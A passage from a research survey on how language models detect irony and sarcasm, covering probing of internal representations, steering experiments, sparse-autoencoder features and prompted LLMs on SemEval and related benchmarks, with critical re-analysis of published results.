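These results favour shallow cues as the larger cause, although neither explanation excludes the other. The rephrased tweets from iSarcasmEval could help to separate them. Given a sarcastic tweet and its author's plain version, a classifier trained on debates would have to pick the sarcastic one. Both versions have the same topic, and the classifier only has to rank them, so the threshold doesn't matter. In the study by Abu Farha and colleagues, the majority of readers chose correctly in 97% of 200 such pairs and the best contest system in 87%. A debate model that scored near 50% would have learned nothing that applies to tweets. A high score would be harder to interpret, because authors often drop exaggerations and exclamation marks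 when they rephrase a tweet, and a model could rely on those cues alone.

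## Probing internal representations for irony

Probing uses a model's internal vectors, whereas the tests so far use a classifier's answers or scores for individual words. A researcher runs posts through a pretrained model without changing its weights, saves a vector for each post and trains a simple classifier on those vectors. If this classifier can separate ironic posts from sincere ones, the vectors contain something that correlates with irony.

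### Frozen vectors for the Dutch tweets

The Ghent team ran such an experiment on its Dutch tweets, although it was looking for a better detector and not for an explanation. It took vectors from the same pretrained models that it had fine-tuned and trained two linear classifiers on them, logistic regression and a linear SVM. Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, calculates

p(ironic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

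Here h is the frozen vector, w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant term. Training a probe changes only w and b, which is 769 parameters if h has 768 numbers. A fine-tuned model ends with much the same calculation, but fine-tuning also changes the encoder that produces h.

The best probe scored about 0.70, compared with about 0.77 for the best fine-tuned model. Since guessing scores about 0.50, most of the improvement over guessing was available without training the encoder on irony labels. This suggests that pretraining supplies most of what these classifiers use. But an SVM with only lexical features scored about 0.71 on the same tweets, so the frozen vectors may have contributed little more than information about which words occur.

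The 7-point gap also overstates what fine-tuning adds, because the two scores come from different models. The best probe used vectors from the XLM-RoBERTa model that was further trained on tweets. That model scored 0.75 when fine-tuned, about 5 points above the probe, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The large XLM-RoBERTa was the best model after fine-tuning, but its frozen vectors gave poor results.

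One reason for the gap may be that XLM-RoBERTa learned in pretraining to predict hidden tokens, not to summarise a post in one vector, so information about the post may be spread over the vectors of individual words. Fine-tuning could then raise the score just by moving that information to where the final layer can use it. The encoder can also learn regularities of the corpus during fine-tuning, such as differences between tweets from the hashtag search and other tweets by the same users. Testing both the probe and the fine-tuned model on a second corpus would show how much of the gap remains.

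### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model represents each post by two numbers: h₁ is 1 if the post contains strong praise, and h₂ is 1 if it contains an ironic clash. The model labels a post ironic whenever h₁ is 1, regardless of h₂. A probe that reads h₂ would detect every clash, even though the model's labels depend only on praise.

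*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a related mismatch in a speech model. At one layer, a probe distinguished angry, happy and surprised states with 68% accuracy, where chance is 33%. But the directions for steering the model towards these emotions were nearly the same, so adding them to the model's vectors was a poor way to select one emotion over another.

A probe can also learn the task with little help from the model. Control tasks measure this risk. In the usual version, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels in pretraining, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

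Whole tweets need a different control, because a random label for one tweet doesn't help a probe predict the label of another. Each word could instead be given a random label, and each tweet the label of its first word. If a probe predicted 70% of the irony labels and 66% of these control labels correctly, its selectivity, the difference between the two, would be only four points, and its irony score would be weak evidence about what the model had learned.

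Another baseline is a network of the same design with random weights. Its representations still carry information about the input words, but nothing learned from pretraining. Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022), in *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, used a randomly initialised BERT as this baseline when they probed three encoders for metaphor.

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change it. If v is a direction of length 1, they can remove it from a vector with

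h′ = h − (h · v) v

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). In the model with two numbers, removing h₁ would change many of the answers, while removing h₂ would change none. Any edit may disturb a model, so a fair test also removes random directions of the same size and checks that this has less effect.

### Where in the network irony might appear

Probing each layer separately could show at which layer a model begins to distinguish irony, but such studies seem to be very rare. The nearest evidence concerns metaphor and sentiment. Aghazadeh and colleagues found that information about metaphor was most concentrated in the middle layers, where the vectors reflect context, but less than in higher layers. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) also finds that information about positive and negative sentiment is clearest in the middle layers of LLaMA models. Irony could appear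 later than either, since a model has to recognise an evaluation before it can compare that evaluation with the thing being evaluated.

The four combinations of loving or hating an acceptance or a rejection would also make a good test for layer-by-layer probes. If a layer only records the separate words, a linear probe's score is the sum of a contribution from the verb and one from the event, and that sum can't be above zero for both ironic combinations and below zero for both sincere ones. If a linear probe classifies all four correctly, the model must have combined the words by that layer. The test posts would need different verbs and events from the training posts, so that the probe couldn't memorise combinations.

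The source of the texts matters as much as their design. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that models were almost perfect on machine-written sarcasm but no better than chance on human speech. They conclude from the geometry of the hidden vectors, entropy measures and causal interventions that the models exploited the low entropy of generated text, meaning that its words are unusually predictable. Models trained on human tweets do better than chance on similar tweets, so the failure on human speech isn't a general limit on how well language models can handle human irony. But researchers who train a probe on generated sarcasm could easily find a direction for machine-written text and mistake it for irony.

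### The same remark after good and bad news

The most direct test of irony in a model's internal representations comes from robotics. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) control a robot's facial expressions with the hidden vectors of the language model that writes the robot's replies. They used sarcasm to test whether the signal from these vectors reflects the situation or only the words.

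Their signal for pleasantness, called valence, does not come from a trained probe. A language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and multiplying that vector by the current hidden vector gives the token's score as the next token. The team took the 50 most pleasant and 50 most unpleasant words from a lexicon of human ratings, skipping words that the model splits into pieces. It averaged the output vectors of each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. If v is this direction and h is the final-layer vector at some word, the valence there is

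V = s (v · h) / |h| + b

The constants s and b put the readings on a scale from −1 to 1. For single words outside the two groups, readings along the direction correlated well with human ratings (rank correlation 0.84 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small model in the main experiment).

For the sarcasm test, the team built 200 triplets from iSarcasmEval, a corpus in which authors label their own tweets. Each item has one sentence of context followed by a quoted remark. The sarcastic version puts a positive remark after bad news, and the sincere version puts the same remark after good news. The third version repeats the bad news but follows it with an explicitly negative remark.

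Valence at the main positive word of the remark, such as "well", was on average 0.22 lower in the sarcastic version than in the sincere one, across 194 of the triplets. At the end of the item, it was 0.19 lower across all 200. For the larger Llama-3.2-3B, the differences were 0.16 and 0.20.

The remark is identical in both versions, so the drop means that the model doesn't give words such as "well" a fixed valence. But it doesn't show that the model recognised sarcasm. In these models, each word's vector includes information from everything before it, so bad news could lower the valence of the words that follow, whether or not they are ironic.

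The way the team built the direction makes this more likely. Since v comes from the output vectors, v · h is proportional to the average next-token score of the 50 pleasant words minus that of the 50 unpleasant ones, so it measures whether the model favours pleasant or unpleasant words for its next token. After a sentence about a rejected paper, a model should favour unpleasant words even if it has missed the irony. The direction does affect what the model writes, which weakens the usual objection that a model may not use what a probe finds, but a model can write a gloomier continuation without recognising irony.

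Liu, Huang and colleagues also found that the sarcastic and plainly negative versions had similar valence at the end, with 81.5% of the pairs less than 0.15 apart. This is what we would expect if the model interpreted both remarks as complaints, but also if the bad news determined the valence and the remark hardly mattered. The 0.15 threshold is also loose, since the sarcastic and sincere versions differ by only 0.19 on average.

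The experiment lacks a sincere positive remark after bad news. Suppose a journal rejects Maya's paper, but the editor sends four pages of helpful advice. When Maya says "That's so kind", she means it. If the editor instead calls the paper a waste of ink, the same words are ironic, though the paper is rejected in both cases.

If the valence at "kind" were 0.40 after good news and 0.18 in the ironic case, a reading near 0.18 for Maya's sincere thanks would mean that bad news explains the whole drop. A reading near 0.40 would show that the model distinguishes the two uses of the remark. But the helpful editor makes the first context a little more cheerful, so testers should choose pairs with the same valence just before the remark. The existing triplets allow a rougher check. If valence falls as much at words like "the" as at "well", the drop has little to do with the evaluation.

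### Probes that agree on labels but not on examples

A probe that works on a new corpus may still be detecting a different property there. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) show this for rhetorical questions, which often accompany sarcasm in online debates. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, labeled by whether the writer was asking for information or making a point. They mainly studied Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

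Their simplest probe needs no training. It subtracts the average vector of the informational questions from that of the rhetorical ones, and scores each new text by how far its vector extends in the resulting direction. They also trained logistic regression and a linear SVM. They measured success by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a classification threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rhetorical question scores higher than a randomly chosen informational one.

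The trained probes scored about 0.80 to 0.90 on the corpus they came from and 0.70 to 0.80 on the other, where guessing would score 0.50. By the usual standard, this is successful transfer. However, the directions from the two corpora had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.4, and they ranked the texts quite differently. The Jaccard overlap between the 20% of texts that a probe from each corpus scored as most rhetorical was often below 0.2. At an overlap of 0.2, the two selections share a third of their texts, compared with a fifth for two random selections.

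The top-ranked texts suggest that the Reddit direction responds to long arguments in which a question such as "Who but us cares?" opens a new step, while the Twitter direction responds to short, abrupt questions. The Reddit text ranked first by the Twitter direction was only 230th in the Reddit direction's ranking, and the text it ranked second was a real request for information. Yao and colleagues conclude that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions instead of one.

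The low overlap is weaker evidence for that than it seems. Different kinds of probe trained on the same corpus had a top overlap of only about 0.25, so much of the disagreement would remain without any change of corpus. The bottom selections overlapped more, at 0.3 to 0.4, which Yao and colleagues interpret as a sign that rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. But 63% of the Reddit questions are rhetorical. Two probes that separated the classes perfectly and ordered the texts randomly within each class would have overlaps of 0.19 at the top and 0.37 at the bottom, almost exactly the pattern they found. (The Twitter corpus is nearly balanced, so this can't explain the result there.)

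Length may also help the probes transfer, since both directions seem to give longer texts higher scores. The top-scoring 1% of Reddit texts averaged 189 tokens under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter direction, compared with 59 for the whole corpus.

An irony probe's accuracy doesn't show which features it responds to. Two probes might both score 0.75 on tweets, one by responding to exaggeration and the other to praise.

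### Steering a model towards irony

The same subtraction of averages can also be used to change what a model writes. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages by subtracting the average vector of literal examples from that of figurative ones. They then added these directions to a model's vectors while it processed a plain image caption and an instruction to continue the text, with no request for irony. Another language model judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure, and it agreed with a human annotator on 93.5% of a sample of 800.

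The table gives the results across four models when the direction came from a different language than the one the model was writing in.

| Figure | Without steering | With steering | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% | 93 of 120 comparisons |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% | 72 of 120 |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% | 58 of 120 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10 of 48 |

With directions from the same language, irony increased significantly in 14 of 24 model-language combinations, and sarcasm in 6 of 16. The models differed greatly. Qwen3-8B never produced irony in more than 6% of its continuations, while the rate for Qwen3-32B rose by 29 percentage points in German and 10 in English. Random directions of the same strength usually had little effect on the rates of any of the four figures.

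Some of the steered texts contain a real clash. In one, a direction from Chinese irony turned a caption about a woman on the phone into a complaint that the whole office can now hear "how much I love" an urgent task. The sentence also contains "Oh" and "Great", so the direction may have added these markers together with the clash.

The directions may also capture genre, because the English irony examples are the SemEval tweets and the literal examples are image captions. Subtracting the literal average from the ironic one gives a direction from captions towards tweets as well as from literal language towards irony. A model that writes more like a Twitter user will complain more and sometimes use irony.

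Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested this by replacing the captions with non-ironic texts from the same corpora as the ironic ones. For Qwen3-8B, the average gain in irony grew from 2.3 to 13.5 points, so the difference between tweets and captions can't be the main cause for that model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was close to zero with either set. The new comparison is still flawed in English because most of the non-ironic SemEval tweets came from outside the hashtag search.

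A further control steered the model with directions for the wrong figures, for example using those for metaphor, idiom and sarcasm to produce irony. Averaged over all four figures in English and Chinese, the intended figure appeared in 16.1% of texts without steering, 25.3% with the matching directions and 22.8% with the wrong ones. The wrong directions therefore produced nearly three quarters of the gain seen with the matching ones. Metaphor is much more common than the other figures and may dominate these averages, so the share for irony alone could be quite different.

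The study's main claim is that the irony directions of different languages have a part in common. For English irony in Qwen3-32B, the English direction added 10.4 points, while the average of the other languages' directions added 30.8. When the team removed the shared part from the English direction, the gain disappeared. Averaging may cancel the peculiarities of each corpus and leave something closer to irony itself. But it would also preserve any peculiarities the corpora share, such as the use of captions as the literal examples in every language.

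Steering with directions from other languages raised the share of incoherent continuations from Qwen3-8B from 1.5% to 20.9% across all four figures. More importantly for detection, the experiment changes what a model writes, not how it interprets what it reads. A test of detection would remove the irony direction while the model judges "I love it when my paper gets rejected". If the model used that direction to recognise irony, its answer should change to "not ironic", and its answer for the version with "accepted" should stay the same.

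### Automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features

Unlike probes and steering, sparse autoencoders do not start from labelled texts. They are networks that learn to rebuild a model's hidden vectors from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for, often with the help of another language model.

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists one from layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the label "instances of sarcasm or mockery in conversations". It is one of 65,536 features from that layer and is active on about one token in 4,500. When active, it makes the model more likely to continue with words such as "inconvenient", "nice", "convenient" and "handy", which suit a sarcastic remark.

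GPT-4o-mini wrote the label, and the entry lists no example texts to compare it with. Even if the label accurately describes the texts that activate the feature most strongly, it doesn't show whether the feature stays inactive on other sarcastic texts or is weakly active on sincere ones. The feature might respond to mocking phrases such as "how convenient" even when the speaker is sincere. To test the label, researchers could compare the feature's activity on "How convenient!" in a text where a train is cancelled and in one where it arrives early. They could then switch the feature off and check whether the model still recognises the remark about the cancelled train as sarcastic.

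## Prompted large language models on irony tests

A large language model such as GPT-4o can label posts without any training on the dataset. The user gives the model a prompt, such as "Does the following text contain ironic or sarcastic elements?", followed by the post, and the model generates an answer. Zero-shot prompting uses only the instruction and the post. Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples, and chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

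A prompted model is not fine-tuned on the benchmark, so it cannot learn dataset-specific cues from fine-tuning, but it may still pick them up in other ways. Pretraining text contains many posts with #sarcasm still attached, so a model may already associate certain phrases with irony. *Commander-GPT* (2025) describes prompted methods that treated hashtags in general as signs of sarcasm. The SemEval tweets and their labels have also been public since 2018, so both may be in a model's pretraining data.

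The prompt can also introduce its own definition of irony. The prompt in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) counts a discrepancy "between expectations and reality" as irony. This definition covers situational irony, but a model could also apply it to someone who is sincerely surprised.

### Six prompts on the SemEval tweets

*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, from January 2026, compares two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both labelled 1,000 randomly chosen SemEval tweets, about half of them ironic. The one-example prompt contained an ironic tweet, and the few-shot prompt contained two tweets from each class. One chain-of-thought prompt included a worked example of an ironic tweet, and the other only asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another method, self-consistency, ran a chain-of-thought prompt three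 times and took the majority answer.

| Model | Prompt | Ironic tweets recognised | Non-ironic tweets recognised | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain | 80% | 67% | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One example | 83% | 62% | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Few-shot | 78% | 73% | 0.76 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chain-of-thought, with example | 87% | 47% | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chain-of-thought, no example | 89% | 38% | 0.64 | 0.9 |
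| GPT-4o-mini | Self-consistency | 88% | 31% | 0.59 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Plain | 99% | 6% | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | One example | 94% | 28% | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Few-shot | 93% | 28% | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Chain-of-thought, with example | 88% | 37% | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Chain-of-thought, no example | 97% | 11% | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Self-consistency | 96% | 13% | 0.55 | 0.6 |

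The order of these rows by recall on ironic tweets is almost the reverse of their order by accuracy. Gemini with the plain prompt has the highest recall and the lowest accuracy because it answered "ironic" for about 97% of all tweets. F1 on the ironic class, the official SemEval measure, shows little of this problem. With the same prompt, it is 0.69 for Gemini and 0.75 for GPT, and always answering "ironic" would score about 0.68. Macro F1 separates the models clearly, at 0.41 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT.

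The last column, which is not in the study but follows from its figures, separates a model's ability to tell the classes apart from its readiness to answer "ironic". It comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of ironic tweets that the model labels ironic and F is the share of non-ironic tweets that it labels ironic. The function z(p) gives the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. A model that guesses at random has equal H and F, so its d′ is 0 no matter how often it guesses "ironic". For GPT with the plain prompt, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.33) = 0.84 + 0.44 = 1.28. The measure assumes that the model's evidence for the two classes follows normal distributions of equal width, so small differences in d′ mean little.

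Chain-of-thought prompting raised Gemini's F1 for irony detection from 0.41 to 0.60, which the study reports as a 46% improvement. But d′, which measures how well Gemini distinguishes ironic tweets from sincere ones, stayed at about 0.8. The prompt seems mainly to have made Gemini less inclined to answer "ironic". This is uncertain because the published percentages are rounded, so the plain prompt's d′ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1.

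### Whether step-by-step reasoning invents irony

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67. The study's main text describes this drop as not statistically significant, but the interval from its bootstrap test excludes zero. With the worked example and reasoning, GPT recognised 7 more of every 100 ironic tweets but mislabelled 20 more of every 100 non-ironic ones. Few-shot prompting raised accuracy by two points, which was not a significant gain.

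One of the new errors was on a tweet that calls it "kind of amazing" that Denver got two players for one in a basketball trade. GPT had labelled the tweet correctly with the plain prompt. According to its written reasoning, the tweet could be ironic if the writer believed that Denver got a much better deal than expected, but that belief would be a good reason for sincere amazement.

The ironic worked example in the prompt may have tilted GPT's answers towards irony, but it can't be the main reason the model recognised fewer non-ironic tweets. An ironic example without reasoning lowered the share recognised only from 67% to 62%, while reasoning without an example lowered it to 38%. Wrong labels don't explain the drop either, since the labels were the same for every prompt. Asking this model to reason therefore seems to produce ironic readings that it would not otherwise give. When told to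 analyse a post for irony, the model probably describes some discrepancy and then bases its answer on that description.

Gemini changed in the opposite direction, but the example again mattered, and reasoning alone accounts for little of the improvement. Gemini recognised 28% of the non-ironic tweets with one example and no reasoning, 11% with reasoning and no example, and 37% with both.

Voting alone can't have caused such large changes in the self-consistency results. If each run mislabels a tweet with probability q, the majority of three runs mislabels it with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is never more than 0.10 above q. But GPT's false alarms rose by 16 points compared with a single chain-of-thought run, and Gemini's rose by 24. The figures are closer to those for reasoning without an example, so the study may have used that prompt for the self-consistency runs.

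Other research also found that reasoning can hurt performance. *The Register Gap* (2026) cites *SarcasmBench*, a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 did worse than smaller fine-tuned models and chain-of-thought sometimes lowered scores. Its explanation is that people recognise sarcasm as a whole rather than through logical steps. The GPT-4o-mini results are consistent with this, but a poorly worded instruction could also explain them.

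### Three prompts and a vote

*Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, from January 2025, tested a more elaborate zero-shot method, called IDADP, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers first asked the model what irony is and how an annotator should look for it, then worked the answers into three prompts. One has the model identify the part of the text that conveys the opposite of what the writer means, another lists conditions under which a text is not ironic, and the third has the model give a probability, with a threshold of 0.7. The final label is the majority answer across the three prompts.

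On the SemEval tweets, both models scored an F1 of 0.65 with this method and 0.42 to 0.43 with a plain prompt. The study's three fine-tuned encoders scored 0.70 to 0.78. Across six datasets, IDADP averaged 0.71, and the fine-tuned encoders averaged 0.73 to 0.74.

The study reports that IDADP with GPT beat all three encoders on rhetorical questions, with an F1 of 0.82. That figure must be an error, because the published precision and recall are 0.80 and 0.73, and F1 can't be higher than their midpoint, 0.765. The corrected score would be at most slightly above the encoders' 0.74 to 0.75.

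Leaving out the material about irony lowered GPT's F1 from 0.65 to 0.59 on SemEval and from 0.64 to 0.43 on Reddit comments. Voting contributed less, and on three of the six datasets, including SemEval, a single prompt scored higher than the vote, although nobody could have known in advance which prompt would.

The researchers also had GPT restate ironic posts without irony, and compared the results with what the writers said they had meant. The writer of "I think my husband has lost the ability to find the kitchen" meant to ask for a cup of tea, but GPT wrote that the husband "seems to have trouble locating the kitchen". The researchers conclude that the model relies heavily on literal meaning, because its restatements were closer to the original posts than to the writers' explanations. The kitchen example supports this conclusion better than the measure of closeness does. That measure,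 cosine similarity between sentence vectors, is weak evidence because a restatement can reverse the evaluation correctly and still keep nearly all the words, as when GPT changed "your team played well today" to "your team played poorly today".

### Separating literal meaning, context and intention

Two systems from 2025 divide the judgement into parts and assign each to a separate model call, or "agent". *CAF-I* (Liu, Zhou and Hu, June 2025) uses GPT-4o for three such agents. The context agent identifies the people and topics in a text and can search the web for background. The semantic agent compares the literal meaning with the intended one, and the emotion in the text with the emotion the situation would normally cause. The rhetoric agent looks for devices such as exaggeration. The agents then receive each other's analyses, answer again and vote, and a further agent can request one revision.

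CAF-I scored a macro F1 of 0.80 on the official SemEval test tweets, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. Without training on the labels, CAF-I matched the best encoder, for which Potamias and colleagues reported 0.80 on the same tweets and measure in 2020. The CAF-I paper lists fine-tuned RoBERTa at 0.69, which makes CAF-I look much better relative to encoders than it is. CAF-I's web search may also have leaked labels, since a search for a tweet's keywords could find the original with its hashtag.

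In the ablation, removing any one of CAF-I's three agents, including the context agent, lowered its scores on all three datasets. The ablation can't isolate the effect of analyzing intention, because the semantic agent handles intention together with literal meaning and common sense. Removing an agent also leaves two votes instead of three, which makes ties possible, so some of the loss may come from the change in voting.

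Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, from December, calculate the clash explicitly. Their system, WM-SAR, uses GPT-4.1-mini. One agent rates the literal evaluation M from −1 to 1. Another imagines a situation in which someone might write the text, and a third rates how people would normally evaluate that situation, E. The system then computes

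D = M − E

and records whether M and E have opposite signs. For "I love it when my paper gets rejected", M might be 0.9 and E −0.7, so D would be 1.6 and the signs would differ. With "accepted", E might be 0.8 and D only 0.1. A last agent gives a score T from 0 to 1 for how well the text fits a sarcastic intention.

A logistic regression trained on each dataset's labels combines these numbers, so WM-SAR as a whole is not a zero-shot system. On a held-out tenth of the SemEval data, it had a macro F1 of 0.714, compared with 0.698 for GPT-4.1-mini with a plain prompt and 0.694 for fine-tuned BERT. The held-out set has fewer than 500 tweets, which gives a margin of error of about four points, so the three results are practically equal.

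Removing the intention score T lowered performance most on all three of WM-SAR's datasets. Removing the size of D lowered it less, and removing the sign comparison made almost no difference on SemEval. Inoshita and Mizuno conclude that reasoning about intention is the core of sarcasm detection. However, asking whether a text fits a sarcastic intention is nearly the same as asking whether it is sarcastic, so removing T takes away the model's direct judgement and leaves the system to rely on the calculated clash.

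That clash is a weak signal. M and E had opposite signs in only about a quarter of the test texts. Even if all of those texts were sarcastic, comparing signs would identify only about half of the sarcastic texts in a balanced dataset.

The ablation never removes the context step alone, so the step's contribution to WM-SAR is unknown. One weakness of the step is that the model has to infer the situation from the text. WM-SAR missed the sarcasm in "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness", for which M and E were both 0.8. Nothing in the text shows that the publication is bad, and a model that infers the situation from praise will often infer that the praise is deserved.

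Inoshita and Mizuno also reran CAF-I with GPT-4.1-mini, and it scored 0.638, six points below the plain prompt. The different model and test tweets may explain part of the gap from 0.80. A weaker model alone is unlikely to explain it, because the original paper reports 0.81 for CAF-I with Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o. Scores for plain prompts are equally unstable. The CAF-I paper reports 0.68 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemEval, while the study of IDADP reports 0.42. With differences this large between studies, the gain from splitting up the judgement is hard to separate from the effects of wording and test data.

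### The speaker's view and the observer's view

People often disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic, so a prompted model may match one person's view better than another's. Jang and Frassinelli (2025), in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, tested this on their corpus of simulated conversations with Steve. Writers and outside observers had rated both the sarcasm and the writer's annoyance, and sometimes their ratings were complete opposites. In one situation, Steve keeps explaining how people do things in Japan. One writer answered "That's cool to hear!" and reported no sarcasm, but the observers gave the reply the highest possible sarcasm rating.

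The study used prompts without examples to test four open models from 2024: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. It divided the replies by whether the writer's sarcasm and annoyance matched (both high or both low). On matching replies, all four models scored 4 to 12 F1 points higher on the speakers' labels than on the observers'. Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa instead scored 5 and 9 points higher on the observers' labels. Jang and Frassinelli conclude that generative models tend to take the speaker's perspective.

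Dividing the replies this way could produce this result without any perspective-taking. A program that answered "sarcastic" whenever the writer was annoyed, whatever the reply said, would get every speaker label right on the matching replies and every one wrong on the mismatched ones. The prompted models' advantage on speaker labels largely disappeared on the mismatched replies, where they scored between 0.36 and 0.56. The models may have responded to how annoying Steve was.

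A further experiment gives this explanation mixed support. When the prompt stated how annoyed the writer was, the two larger models scored 2 and 5 points higher against the speakers' labels on matching replies, and 7 and 5 points lower on mismatched ones. We would expect this if they treated annoyance as a sign of sarcasm. But Qwen2.5-3B improved by 12 points or more on both kinds of reply. Telling the two 3B models to judge as an outside observer did not improve their scores.

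### Newer models and tests that depend on context

Models can also over-predict sarcasm when they receive images or sound. In *Focus on What You Need* (2026), GPT-4V, a model from 2023, found 97% of the sarcastic posts with a precision of 59%. Together with its accuracy of 71%, these figures imply that it labelled nearly half of the non-sarcastic posts as sarcastic.

*When Models Hear What They Expect* (August 2026) tested models on English and Mandarin speech. Adding the sound of the voice increased false alarms without helping the models find more sarcasm. When the researchers altered only the pitch and pauses of recordings, the false-alarm rate rose to as much as 60%, though neither change matched how speakers in the two corpora sounded when they were sarcastic. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, two generations newer than the Gemini model in the SemEval study, showed the same pattern, so for speech,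 at least, a newer model still relied on a misleading marker.

An older method also did better in a comparison that used the same data and measure. In *SarcasmReasoner* (2026), the best zero-shot model on a set of television clips, Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking (2025), had a macro F1 of 0.63, while a support vector machine trained on the task scored 0.70.

Labelling a remark ironic is also easier than interpreting it. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (September 2026) presents 4,735 Chinese online comments with the preceding conversation and asks what each comment means in that context. Eight models averaged 69% and people 91%. The models often recognised that a comment was ironic or playful but chose the wrong explanation of how the irony worked or what the writer was using it to do.

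*(RSA)^2* (2025) comes close to the context test, in which only the text around a remark changes. It pairs each of 50 ironic scenarios with an edited version in which the speaker means the words literally, and the model chooses among four possible meanings. The paper describes a bias towards literal readings, the opposite of the over-prediction of irony on SemEval. The wording of the question may explain the difference, since asking whether a text is ironic suggests irony, while a list of meanings need not mention it.

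In *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (August 2026), a model chose body language to accompany a character's words. For three sarcastic remarks, it chose behaviour that contradicted the words all three times when it also saw the dialogue, but never when it saw only the remark. Context affected its choices, but the test had only three such remarks and no sincere versions of them. The triplets by Liu and colleagues include sincere versions, but the experiment measured internal valence in small models from 2024 instead of asking for a judgement. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 300 ambiguous remarks with one situation, so it tests whether a model uses context, but not whether its answer changes when only the context changes.

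None of these studies tests a model released in 2026 on the same written remark in both an ironic and a sincere context. Such pairs would show whether a model over-predicts irony, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did.
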